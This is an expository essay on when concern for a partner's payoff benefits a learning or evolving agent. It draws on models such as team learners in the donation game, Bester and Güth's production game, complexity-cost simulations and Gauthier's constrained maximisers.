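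The selfish learner still earns at least as much as the team learner whenever the two are paired. But it can lose overall, just as defectors lost to Tit for Tat overall despite outscoring it in each match, because two selfish learners usually earn nothing from each other, while a team learner eventually earns close to 1 with either kind of partner.

An agent that counts its cumulative payoff must wait longer than 60 steps to benefit, because the comparison uses the payoffs reached by a given step and omits the team learner's earlier losses. Those losses are limited, though, and the later gain of nearly 1 per round lasts as long as the pair stays together. Players in the model revise their strategies after each repeated game, so 60 steps could mean tens of thousands of rounds. An agent that meets its partner only a few dozen times would not benefit from the rule.

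### Why neither objective works alone

McAvoy and colleagues tested each part of the rule against a selfish learner. A learner that pursued only the joint payoff tended to help unconditionally, and its partner learned to defect. When the learner always helps and the partner always defects, the learner gets −1 per round and the partner gets 2. The same happens with any fixed α high enough to make the learner always help.

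A learner that pursued only fairness earned the same payoff as its partner, but usually a low one. Mutual defection is perfectly fair, so this learner has no reason to leave it. A third variant combined fairness with the learner's own payoff instead of the joint payoff, and did about as badly as a selfish learner. Concern for the joint payoff can start cooperation, but the learner also needs fairness to prevent exploitation.

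Even the full rule's success depends on the game. The next table gives the share of runs that came close to the highest possible joint payoff. The payoffs are in the order R, S, T, P, as defined for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Two selfish learners | Team learner and selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game (1, −1, 2, 0) | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best (3, −1, 9, 0) | 5% | Over 99% |
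| Prisoner's dilemma, one-sided help lowers the sum (4, 0, 5, 3) | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, one-sided help lowers the sum (4, 0, 3, 2) | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best (3, 0, 4, −1) | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best (3, 0, 9, −1) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Hero game (1, 3, 2, 0) | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The weakest result, 20%, came in the third game because a team learner can get stuck in mutual defection there. Mutual defection gives a total of 6 and one-sided help gives 5, so a team learner in mutual defection has no reason to help first, even though mutual cooperation would give 8. This can't happen in the donation game, where one player's help always raises the total. Most of the team learner's advantage in the third game comes from being less likely to reach mutual defection.

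In the last two games, selfish learning does as well as team learning or slightly better. In the hero game, both players do best when they choose different actions, which gives one of them 3 and the other 2. Two selfish learners settle into fixed roles, while a team learner gets the pair to take turns, so each averages 2.5. This is fairer, but a selfish learner that is equally likely to end up in either role also expects 2.5. The same is true in the snowdrift game where taking turns is best. Two selfish learners there settle on 9 for one and 0 for the other. Concern for fairness removes the risk of getting the worse role without raising the average, and it slows learning. In this snowdrift game, it also leads a few runs to mutual cooperation, which gives each player only 3.

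These results may slightly overstate how well the team learner does, because for most of the games McAvoy and colleagues picked the value of σ that earned it the most against a selfish learner. They report similar results when σ is 0.25 in all the main examples.

### When a fixed weight is enough

In a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer argued in 2018 that a learner in such games can benefit from giving weight to its partner's reward. McAvoy and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that objectives mixing the two players' payoffs can do better than selfish learning in stag hunts.

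The stag hunt with payoffs 5, 1, 4 and 2 shows why. If both players defect, a selfish agent that switches to cooperation falls from 2 to 1. An agent with weight α on its partner's payoff values cooperating with a defector at 1 + 4α and defecting at 2 + 2α, so it cooperates if α exceeds 1/2. Its selfish partner then earns 5 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. Compared with mutual defection, the agent loses 1 per round while its partner is learning and gains 3 per round afterwards.

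A smaller weight also helps, by making the agent less cautious. A selfish agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate, but with α = 1/4 that threshold falls to 20%. Unlike in the donation game, the agent needs no protection from exploitation, because a selfish partner gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. A fixed, unconditional concern for the partner's payoff can therefore increase the agent's own earnings in a stag hunt.

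### What evolution does with a learner's rewards

McAvoy and colleagues designed the team learner, so its success doesn't show that other processes would produce a similar objective. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) let the objective evolve. Their learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one partner and tend to repeat actions they find rewarding. Each learner inherits four numbers that determine how rewarding or punishing it finds each outcome of a round. The actual payoffs determine how many offspring it has.

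In this model, a pair can settle permanently on an outcome only if both players find it rewarding. A learner that likes mutual cooperation but dislikes helping a defector can learn to cooperate with a similar partner, and it learns to stop helping a permanent defector. A learner that likes every outcome in which it helps will keep helping the defector.

Dridi and Akçay first analysed competition between four types of learner. Each of the other types could invade a population of learners that always liked helping, and these helpers survived only in mixed populations and under special conditions. In simulations with a much wider range of rewards, learners that liked mutual cooperation and disliked being exploited did well, but learners that simply liked defecting still averaged 15–20% of the population over the long run. When pairs met for only 10 rounds instead of 150, these defectors were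 the most common type, because the learners that liked mutual cooperation didn't have time to learn whom to stop helping.

Even an agent with α = 0 would find mutual cooperation rewarding, because the agent earns b − c from it, so a taste for mutual cooperation isn't necessarily concern for a partner. Dridi and Akçay acknowledge that some of their results could reflect an accurate sense of the learner's own gain, so they ran further simulations in which the reward depended explicitly on both players' payoffs.

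On average, the separate weight on the partner's payoff, which corresponds to α, was negative, though it moved towards zero as the benefit of cooperation rose relative to its cost. When that ratio was high enough, a different kind of concern evolved that depended on the product of the two payoffs, so the learner valued its partner's gains more when it was doing well itself. Mutual cooperation still did not become more common. Mutual defection became rarer, but it was replaced by one player helping while the other defected.

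These results support McAvoy and colleagues' finding that unconditional concern is a poor objective for a learner in a prisoner's dilemma. They give less support to the idea that evolution would favour concern over selfish learning in general. McAvoy and colleagues' learner beat one selfish rule, whereas Dridi and Akçay's learners faced many alternatives, and several selfish alternatives persisted.

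### Whether better selfish learning removes the advantage

A selfish learner might do better if it switched more reliably to the action with the higher payoff. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) studies selfish learners that differ in this reliability, or sensitivity, and that can only help or defect, without conditional strategies. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the model implies that a learner with sensitivity s helps in a fraction 1/(1 + eˢ) of rounds, which is about 12% at a sensitivity of 2 and 0.7% at 5. The average payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own first.

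| | Partner's sensitivity is 2 | Partner's sensitivity is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's sensitivity is 2** | 0.12, 0.12 | −0.11, 0.23 |
| **Agent's sensitivity is 5** | 0.23, −0.11 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Each agent earns more by being more accurate, but two accurate learners earn less than two inaccurate ones. Defection is the best reply to a partner's present behaviour here, and accuracy helps a selfish learner find it, which makes the original problem worse.

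In some snowdrift games, the less accurate learner earns more. In one example, a pair can settle on an outcome where the less accurate learner gets 0.1 and its partner gets 1.5. The less accurate learner often leaves this outcome by mistake, because leaving lowers its payoff by only 0.1. Its partner then switches too, which reverses the payoffs. The less accurate learner would now lose more by switching, so it switches less often. Like the team learner, it benefits from moves that lower its immediate payoff but change its partner's behaviour, though it gives no weight to anyone else's payoff.

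Selfish learners can also reach cooperation if they adapt to many partners at once. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners. Each repeatedly adjusted its strategy in the direction that most increased its average payoff against the whole population. When they all learned at the same speed, the population ended up always defecting, but when their speeds varied widely, it ended up with a generous form of Tit for Tat and earned almost as much as possible.

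Helping recovered because some agents learned slowly. Most of the random starting strategies don't reward help enough to make it worthwhile, so at first everyone learns to help less. Fast learners also stop returning help, but some slow learners still return it when forgiveness has disappeared from the population. These slow learners make helping profitable, first for other agents that return help and eventually for everyone. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the final strategy always returns help and forgives half of all defections. An agent facing this strategy gets the same payoff whatever it does, so concern for others would neither raise nor lower its earnings.

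This removes the team learner's advantage in such populations, as it was removed among the thousand selfish learners described earlier, who also reached cooperation. However, an agent can't create the variation in learning speeds by itself, and the result doesn't apply to an isolated pair. Small random errors in learning also led Wolfe and Plotkin's population to cooperate, even when everyone learned at the same speed, but two learners with such errors still ended up defecting. The team learner therefore keeps its advantage over this kind of selfish learning in a lasting relationship with one selfish learner.

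A selfish learner with foresight is a stronger rival than the selfish learners so far, which treat their partners' strategies as fixed when they update their own. Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed a method called "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which takes into account how the partner will learn. A selfish agent that did this perfectly could follow the first four stages of the escape from mutual defection, accepting a loss of 0.05 per round at stage 3 because it expects to earn 1.4 at stage 4. It would then have no reason to move on to stage 5, which reduces its payoff to 1, as long as its partner continued to help.

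A further simulation by McAvoy and colleagues suggests that such gains are achievable. They designed a coercive learner that pursues the joint payoff only while its own payoff is at least twice its partner's, and otherwise tries to restore that ratio. Against a selfish learner, it averaged 1.18 per round, more than the team learner's 1, while its partner averaged 0.59. Two team learners can get 1 each, but two coercive learners would do badly, because they can't each earn twice what the other does unless both earn nothing.

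Foresight also requires more information. A team learner has to know how a change in its strategy would affect both players' payoffs. An agent that anticipates its partner's learning also has to know how the partner revises its strategy, which McAvoy and colleagues consider a substantial demand. If the agent wrongly expects its partner to respond to incentives, it will give up some of its own payoff trying to teach the partner something it never learns. The team learner makes the same kind of sacrifice without predicting anything, and its concern for fairness limits how much it can lose.

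## A production game in which each side can see the other's concern

The team learner changed its partner's behaviour slowly, by making help more rewarding for the partner. A partner that can see an agent's objective before acting can respond immediately, even if they play only once. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, analysed a game in which a selfish partner who sees that an agent cares about the partner's payoff changes its behaviour in a way that benefits the agent. The partner does this to raise its own payoff, so the agent doesn't need its gratitude.

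### The game

Two producers each choose how much to make. Unlike help in the donation game, output can be any amount. If the agent makes x and its partner makes y, the agent receives

x × (k·y + m − x).

The part in brackets is what the agent earns per unit. It starts at m, falls by 1 for each unit the agent makes, and changes by k for each unit the partner makes. The partner's output makes the agent's output more valuable if k is positive, as a busy café may help the bookshop next door, and less valuable if k is negative, as when two people fish in the same lake.

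Each producer maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's. If the agent makes slightly more, its objective changes at the rate

m + k·y − 2x + α·k·y.

The first three terms are the effect on its own payoff, and the last is the effect on its partner's payoff, weighted by α. The agent's best reply, meaning the output it prefers given what its partner makes, is the point where this rate is zero:

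x = m/2 + (1 + α)(k/2)·y.

With m = 1 and k = 0.5, a selfish producer produces 0.5 plus a quarter of its partner's output. A producer that puts a weight of α = 1/3 on its partner's payoff produces 0.5 plus a third of its partner's output. Each knows the other's weight, and they settle on the pair of outputs that are best replies to each other.

### What the concern costs and what it brings back

Two selfish producers make 0.667 each and earn 0.444 each. Suppose one of them puts a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff, and the other, still selfish, can see this. The concerned producer makes 0.727. If its partner kept making 0.667, this extra output would lower the concerned producer's earnings by 0.0037. But the extra output makes the partner's own output more valuable, so the partner increases it to 0.682, which adds 0.0055 to the concerned producer's earnings. The concerned producer therefore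 earns 0.446, a gain of 0.0018.

The next table gives the results for several weights against a selfish partner who sees them.

| Agent's α | Agent's output | Partner's output | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.4444 | 0.4444 |
| 0.26 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.4464 | 0.4605 |
| 1/3 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.4463 | 0.4649 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.4286 | 0.5102 |

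An agent earns more than it would by being selfish if the weight α it puts on its partner's payoff is between 0 and about 0.52. At α = 1, the agent produces so much that its partner's response no longer covers the cost. The partner gains more than the agent in every row where the agent cares about its partner, so an agent that judged itself by its relative position would reject this concern even when it would raise the agent's own earnings.

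In the donation game, the choice between caring and not caring was itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfishness always earned more. Here a weight of 1/3 earns more than selfishness against both kinds of partner:

| | Partner is selfish | Partner has α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is selfish** | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.465, 0.446 |
| **Agent has α = 1/3** | 0.446, 0.465 | 0.469, 0.469 |

In the donation game, helping lowers a selfish partner's payoff by 1 whatever the agent does, so the partner defects even when it sees that the agent cares about the partner's payoff. In the production game, however, a selfish partner's best output rises with the agent's output.

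### Where the stable weight comes from

A weight is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has it, a newcomer with a different weight does worse. Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1. In 2000 Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the analysis to all weights, including negative ones, and Possajennikov's formula for the single stable weight is

α = k/(2 − k).

When k = 0.5, this is 1/3. The formula follows from comparing an agent that cares with one that is selfish but can commit itself to an output in advance. Let s be the amount by which the partner raises its output for each extra unit the agent makes. A selfish agent that could commit itself would increase its output until

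m + k·y − 2x + s·k·x = 0,

where the last term is the value of the partner's response. An agent with weight α stops where

m + k·y − 2x + α·k·y = 0.

The two agents choose the same output if α·y = s·x. When both producers make the same amount, this becomes α = s, so the best weight equals the rate at which the partner responds. If the partner also has weight α, its best reply gives s = (1 + α)k/2. Setting α = s and solving gives α = k/(2 − k).

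A selfish agent can do this calculation too, but it cannot benefit from the answer if both sides choose at the same time. Its best output against a selfish partner would be 0.714 if the partner expected this and produced 0.679. But if the partner produces 0.679, a selfish agent would rather produce 0.670. The partner knows this, so the two end up back at 0.667. Genuine concern solves the problem because the agent wants to produce more than would maximise its own payoff at that moment.

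Both producers would earn more if they each held a higher weight than the stable one, α = 1/3. When both have α = 1, each produces 1 and earns 0.5, compared with 0.469 at the stable weight. But if only one lowers its weight to 1/3, it earns 0.52 and the other earns 0.45. The choice between a weight of 1/3 and a weight of 1 is therefore another prisoner's dilemma.

### When the same reasoning favours spite

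If k = −0.5, the stable weight is −0.2. A producer with this spiteful weight produces more than a selfish one would, because extra output lowers its partner's payoff. A selfish partner who sees this produces less, because its own output has lost value. The table compares this game with two in which k is positive, again with m = 1.

| k | Stable α | Two selfish producers | Stable α facing a selfish partner | Two producers with the stable α |
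|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.160 each | 0.161, partner 0.156 | 0.156 each |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.444 each | 0.446, partner 0.465 | 0.469 each |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.826 each | 0.855, partner 1.317 | 1.994 each |

Spite, like concern, spreads because it earns the individual more against a selfish partner. But once everyone is spiteful, everyone earns less than if everyone were selfish. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a stronger case of spite between two people fishing in a common lake, with m = 10 and a weight of −1/2. A spiteful fisher earns 16.02 against a selfish one, just above the 16 that two selfish fishers each earn, but two spiteful fishers earn only 14.8 each.

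Bester and Güth recognised that the outcome depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if more effort by one player makes extra effort more worthwhile for the other, as in much teamwork, and substitutes if it makes extra effort less worthwhile. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull extended the rule to a wide class of games with smooth payoffs, in which each player maximises its own payoff plus α times its partner's. The stable value of α is positive for complements, negative for substitutes, and zero if neither player's effort affects the return on the other's.

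Players can benefit from each other's actions even when those actions are substitutes. Suppose two people contribute to something they both use, and each has less reason to contribute when the other contributes more. If one of them visibly cares about the other and contributes more, the other can contribute less. Someone who visibly doesn't care will contribute little, and their partner will make up part of the shortfall. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to want a positive weight on its partner's payoff here, even though its partner's cooperation is valuable.

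*Human Relations in the Workplace* (Rotemberg, 1994) proposes that altruistic feelings towards colleagues can be individually rational when each worker's best choice depends on what the others do. It considers workers who share pay based on joint output, and also relationships between supervisors and subordinates. Alger suggests a broader prediction about families, whose members have years to observe one another. Hunting whales in the Arctic arguably rewarded joint effort more than farming did, so evolution may have produced more generosity within families there. Researchers could test this conjecture about the past by measuring how much people in different places will give up for relatives.

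### What happens when partners can't see the weight

Suppose the partner can't see the agent's weight of 1/3 and produces 0.667, as it would with a selfish agent. The agent produces 0.722 and earns 0.441, less than the 0.444 it would earn by being selfish.

Concern is also unstable if everyone starts with it. If all producers have α = 1/3 and expect the same of others, each produces 0.75 and earns 0.469. A selfish newcomer whom the others can't identify produces 0.6875 and earns 0.473. As such newcomers become more common, the remaining producers expect lower output from their partners and reduce their own. Output drifts towards 0.667 and the payoff towards 0.444, which is worse for everyone than at the start.

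*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) proved a general version of this result. When agents can't observe one another's preferences, self-interested preferences are stable in almost any standard setting, as long as the population forms a large number of separate groups to play the game. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya also found that hidden preferences lead back to self-interest in games with a finite number of actions. The number of groups matters because, as Alger explains, one unusual agent joining a small population can noticeably change what the others expect to meet, so they adjust their behaviour even though they can't tell who the unusual agent is.

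These results assume that agents meet at random and that they have correct expectations about how others will act. Alger reports that pure self-interest is no longer stable if agents with the same preferences are more likely to meet. The preference that replaces it gives weight to what would happen if the partner acted as the agent does, which differs from caring about the partner's payoff. Gamba (2011) found that hidden unselfish preferences can succeed if correct expectations are replaced by a weaker assumption called self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs fit what they observe but may be wrong about situations that never arise.

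Most real cases lie between full visibility and none. Suppose a selfish partner sees the agent's weight in some meetings and assumes the agent is selfish in the rest. Suppose also that the agent knows which kind of meeting it is in. With α = 1/3, the agent gains 0.0018 when the partner sees the weight and loses 0.0031 when it doesn't, so the partner must see it in at least 63% of meetings for the agent to come out ahead on average. With α = 0.05, the gain is 0.0007 and the loss is 0.00007, which lowers the threshold to 9%.

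A small weight needs so little visibility because a selfish agent is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is nearly flat. Moving slightly away from the top barely lowers the agent's payoff, so even a small favorable response from the partner can outweigh the loss. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved that, in a very wide class of games with smooth payoffs and visible preferences, some other preference can invade a population of purely selfish agents. The fishing example shows that this preference need not be kind.

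### Partners who adjust to each other over time

Repeated interaction can take the place of visible preferences. Suppose two selfish producers have each settled at an output of 0.667, and one starts to give the other's payoff a weight of 1/3, which the other can't see. They take turns choosing their best reply to the other's latest output, and both receive payoffs after every adjustment. The concerned producer raises its output to 0.722 and at first earns 0.441. Its partner sees the higher output and raises its own to 0.681, after which the concerned producer earns 0.446. By the third adjustment, the concerned producer's total payoff is higher than if it had stayed selfish.

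The partner needs to know only how much the agent produces, and the agent may not need to care about the partner's payoff. Alger points out that the best reply of a producer with weight α has the same form as the response rules in biologists' models of negotiation, where an animal inherits a fixed way of responding to its partner's last move. An agent that produces 0.5 plus a third of its partner's last output would have the same output record whether it cared about the partner or just followed the rule.

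A selfish agent that knows how its partner adjusts does slightly better than either by holding its output at 0.714. It loses less than the concerned producer in the first round and then earns 0.4464 per round, while the concerned producer settles at 0.4463. The plan works here because the partner responds to what the agent has actually made. It wouldn't work in a single simultaneous game, where the partner would expect the agent to cut back.

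Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues (2009), in *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*, studied interactions in which each individual gradually changes its action in whatever direction feels more rewarding, until neither wants to change further. Both the individuals' objectives and this process of adjustment shape the result, and the payoffs at the point where they stop determine which objectives spread. They found that evolution can favour individuals who want to raise their partners' payoffs, even when the partners are unrelated.

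Akçay, in *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses*, illustrates the model with two capuchin monkeys, one with apples and the other with carrots. Each can give food to the other, and its payoff is

√(amount received) − (amount given)².

Each monkey's objective in this model is its own payoff multiplied by a power of its partner's payoff. The stable exponent is 0.3246. Two monkeys with this exponent each give about 0.19 and earn about 0.40, while the best possible result is about 0.47 each. A selfish monkey gives nothing, whatever its partner does, and two selfish monkeys earn nothing. If a monkey's objective were instead its own payoff plus α times its partner's, the amount it gave would depend only on α and not on what it received. The monkeys' actions would then be neither complements nor substitutes, and the stable α would be zero.

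The result depends on the form of the objective. A monkey that multiplies the payoffs acts as if α, the weight it puts on its partner's payoff, were 0.3246 times its own payoff divided by its partner's. When the partner gives more, the monkey's own payoff rises and the partner's falls, so α rises and the monkey gives more in return. This is close to the intrinsic reciprocity that Sobel describes. A monkey that cuts its own donation therefore receives less, which makes the cut unprofitable.

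The model is also limited as evidence for a lone agent. A fully selfish partner still gives nothing in this game, so concern can bring a return only from partners who already have some concern of their own. The comparison also omits what the monkeys gain or lose before they settle. When Akçay and colleagues made the actions complementary, so that carrots were worth more to a monkey with more apples, the stable level of concern rose.

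### A fixed action does as well in a single game

In the production game, an agent with concern for its partner earns more because the concern commits it to a higher output. An agent without concern could make the same commitment, for example by always producing 0.75 and telling its partner in advance. A partner with α = 1/3 would then also produce 0.75, and the agent would earn 0.469, the same as it would with a weight of 1/3.

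DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, modeled a population with two kinds of agents. Some place a visible weight, α, on their partner's payoff and respond to whomever they meet. Others always take the same action, which their partners know in advance. When both kinds are possible, concern is no longer the only stable outcome. No newcomer does strictly better in a population where everyone has α = 1/3, but agents that always make 0.75 do equally well and can become more common by chance. A population in which everyone always makes 0.667 can also persist. A concerned newcomer earns only 0.441 there, the same as when its weight is hidden, because its partner doesn't respond to its weight in either case.

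Ignoring the other side's objective also protects an agent from spite. When k = −0.5, a spiteful agent gains by making a selfish partner reduce its output. If the partner instead always makes 0.4, the output two selfish producers would choose, the spiteful agent earns 0.1596, less than the 0.16 it would earn by being selfish.

The case for concern weakens further when computation is taken into account. Responding to each partner takes more computation than repeating a single action, so DiGiovanni and colleagues subtracted a small amount from the responsive agents' payoffs. However small the deduction, the only stable strategy is to take the action that two selfish players would choose, regardless of the partner. Agents that always make 0.75 can now displace concerned ones, because they earn the same before the deduction and aren't subject to it. But an agent that always makes 0.6875 can exploit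 them in turn, earning 0.473 from them. The best fixed reply to 0.6875 is lower again, and the process ends at 0.667.

Penalizing complexity can also protect an inefficient outcome. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that if agents can have any preferences and can see one another's, only populations with efficient outcomes are stable. Suppose everyone makes 0.75 and earns 0.469. A new type could make 0.75 with existing agents, earning 0.469, and 1 with its own type, earning 0.5. Game theorists call this strategy the "secret handshake". DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such an agent incurs a larger complexity penalty for telling its partners apart, and they show that in a single game this penalty prevents it from invading a population that always takes the selfish action.

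### One rule for many games

An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while an agent with a weight can use the same weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two versions of the production game with different values of k. They subtracted a small amount from an agent's payoff for each different fixed action it used. For agents with a weight, they subtracted that amount once, plus 0.00001 for the ability to work out responses. Each simulation had ten agents and ran for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent usually switched to the best strategy against a randomly chosen member of the population, but occasionally tried a random strategy.

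When the charge per action was high enough, populations almost always ended up with a single weight. In one set of simulations, half the games had k close to zero and the other half had k between −0.9 and 0.9. The weight that evolved had the same sign as the larger k and grew with it. It stayed near zero when both values were within 0.1 of zero, because there was then little to gain from influencing the partner.

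In another set, k was 0.5 in some games and −0.5 in the rest. On their own, these games have stable weights of 1/3 and −0.2, so any single weight is a compromise. An equal mixture produced a positive weight, and the weight was almost exactly zero when 70% of the games had the negative k. One likely reason the results favoured concern is that payoffs are larger when k is positive. When k was −0.75 in some games and 0.05 in the others, the population became spiteful even if only a small minority of games had the negative k, and raising their share beyond about 10% made little further difference.

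For most mixtures of games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, populations with no payoff deduction for extra actions ended up making the selfish choice in each game, and their combined payoffs were nearly the lowest in the simulations. With a deduction of 0.0015 per action, populations ended up with a single weight on the partner's payoff in every mixture. Their combined payoffs were at their highest when no more than 70% of the games had the negative k. When 90% did, the population was spiteful and its combined payoffs were close to the lowest for that mixture. With deductions between zero and 0.0015, populations alternated between selfish agents that respond to their partners and agents with fixed actions that exploit those responses.

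A charge of 0.0015 is small next to a payoff of 0.444, but it is 150 times the charge for working out responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic. They argue that an agent is charged only once for the ability to reason, whereas it must learn a separate habit for each situation and recognise when to use it. They also suggest, without testing it, that artificial agents trained by reward could develop such preferences, because training often penalises complex strategies.

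DiGiovanni and colleagues assume in all their simulations that partners can see one another's weights. They defend this by citing earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, players who update their beliefs over repeated encounters learn each other's objectives. They also concede that players often have reason to misrepresent what they want, a problem that is more serious in a prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish agent can exploit its partner by passing for a concerned one.

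## A prisoner's dilemma in which concern is recognised, faked or bound by contract

A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma defects whether or not its partner shows concern for it, whereas a selfish producer responds to that concern. Visible concern can therefore raise an agent's earnings in this game only if some partners cooperate conditionally and the concern meets their condition. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on agents who cooperate conditionally.

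### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, asked whether egoism defeats itself. His egoist is anyone who maximises a value of their own that has no necessary link to what other people value, so an egoist need not be greedy. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian won't be there, and Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. Jane only has to estimate how likely Brian's father is to need him. But if Brian wants to go only when Jane does, each has to guess what the other expects. Gauthier calls the first kind of choice parametric, because Jane can treat her surroundings as fixed, and the second strategic. He thinks egoism fails only in strategic choices.

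Two egoists in the donation game get 0 each when they could have had 2 each. Gauthier grants that this isn't enough to show that egoism is self-defeating. Either egoist can reply that it chose the best action open to it, since cooperating alone would have earned it −1. It can also say that it missed out on the 2 points because the other player defected: "He is the victim of their choices, not his own." To show that egoism is self-defeating, one has to show that an individual egoist would earn more by not being an egoist.

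Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is to compare dispositions instead of single actions. Mintoff sets out the argument in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993). A straightforward maximiser always takes the action it expects to earn the most. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects to earn more by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated, even if defecting would earn it more still. In the donation game, if its partner helps with probability q, a constrained maximiser earns 3q − 1 on average by helping and 0 if everyone defects, so it helps when q is above 1/3.

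Suppose that players can see each other's dispositions, and that a share p of the population are constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser gets 0 from every partner, because neither player helps the other. A constrained maximiser gets 2 from others like itself and 0 from the rest, for an average of 2p. The constrained maximiser earns more unless p is zero.

This agent has an α of 0, so it gives its partner's payoff no weight, but it passes up the extra point it could get by defecting on a cooperator. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument for this disposition into two steps: it is rational to acquire it because of what it earns, and rational to act on it once acquired. Philosophers have disputed both. The second step affects an agent's cumulative payoff only through its partners' responses. If a clear-headed agent would drop the disposition when the time came to help,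 a partner who could see this would not help either.

### What two conditional cooperators do when they meet

Mintoff describes a gap in the argument. Each of two constrained maximisers will help if it expects the other to help, and each knows this about the other. This is consistent with both helping, but also with both waiting forever. One repair defines constrained maximisers as agents that help other constrained maximisers, but this is circular. Another assumes that they share some further property and look for it in one another, but doesn't specify the property.

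The gap becomes a practical problem when the players are computer programs that can read and run each other's code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two such programs can get stuck in an endless loop, each trying to work out what the other will do. The philosopher Peter Danielson managed to write a program that approximates constrained maximisation and cooperates with its own copy. He also wrote a "reciprocal cooperator", which helps only partners whose help depends on its own. With the payoffs of the donation game, the programs earn the following per meeting.

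| Agent | Partner always helps | Partner always defects | Partner is constrained | Partner is reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defects | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained maximiser | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator earns at least as much as every other program against every partner here, because it works out whether its partner's help depends on its own and exploits partners whose help doesn't. An agent with a visible, fixed α of 1/2 always helps, so it belongs in the first row. Constrained maximisers reward it, but no more than they reward each other, and reciprocal cooperators exploit it.

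### When partners can only partly read each other

People are not transparent. Gauthier thought they were at least "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance would allow. Let r be the chance that a constrained maximiser recognises another one and helps it, and let e be the chance that it mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and helps it. In the donation game, the average payoffs are

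constrained: 2rp − e(1 − p)

straightforward: 3ep.

Constraint earns more when r/e is greater than 1 + 1/(2p).

| Share of constrained maximisers (p) | How many times likelier correct recognition must be than a mistake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| Almost 100% | 1.5 |

If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time and make up half the population, they can be fooled by up to 45% of the straightforward maximisers they meet and still do as well as them. If they make up a tenth of the population, the limit falls to 15%.

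Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's version of this calculation by adding accidental exploitation, in which one of two constrained maximisers helps and the other fails to recognise it. These accidents don't change the threshold in the donation game, because helping costs 1 and brings the partner 3 whatever the partner does. Franssen still judged the argument defective because, he argued, it works only for a single actor entering a population of people who follow simple rules and make no rational choices of their own.

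The formula has this problem because it takes p as given. Mintoff reports a similar complaint that Gauthier's agents treat other people's actions as open but their dispositions as settled. With full visibility and only these two dispositions, the complaint does not affect the payoffs, because constraint earns at least as much at every value of p. With partial visibility it does, because an agent that expects few others to be constrained should stay straightforward, and if everyone reasons this way, p stays low. The case that survives Franssen's criticism is still useful to a self-interested agent, because it often has to deal with partners whose habits are already formed.

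### Choosing to have a conscience

An agent with a conscience doesn't want to do the profitable things that a constrained maximiser has to stop itself from doing. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes a self-interested person would choose if they could. His example is blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is an advantage where trust matters. The problems he had in mind require people to commit themselves to acts they will later want to avoid. In the donation game, cheating a cooperator earns one point more than cooperating, so guilt worth more than one point is enough to prevent this.

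Partners then have to find out who has a conscience, and Frank also considered what happens when checking lowers the checker's payoff. Suppose that a check is always accurate and reduces that payoff by 0.25. People with a conscience who check help only others with a conscience, and those who don't check help everyone. Cheats never help. If a share h of the population has a conscience, a conscientious person earns 2h − 0.25 by checking and 3h − 1 by not checking. The two are equal when h is 75%.

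When h is above 75%, checking loses more points than it saves, so people with a conscience help everyone. A cheat earns 3h, one point more than someone with a conscience, so cheats become more common. Below 75%, people with a conscience check and cheats earn nothing, so those with a conscience become more common as long as they are more than 12.5% of the population. Their share therefore tends towards 75%, where four in nine of them check and both types average 1.25 points.

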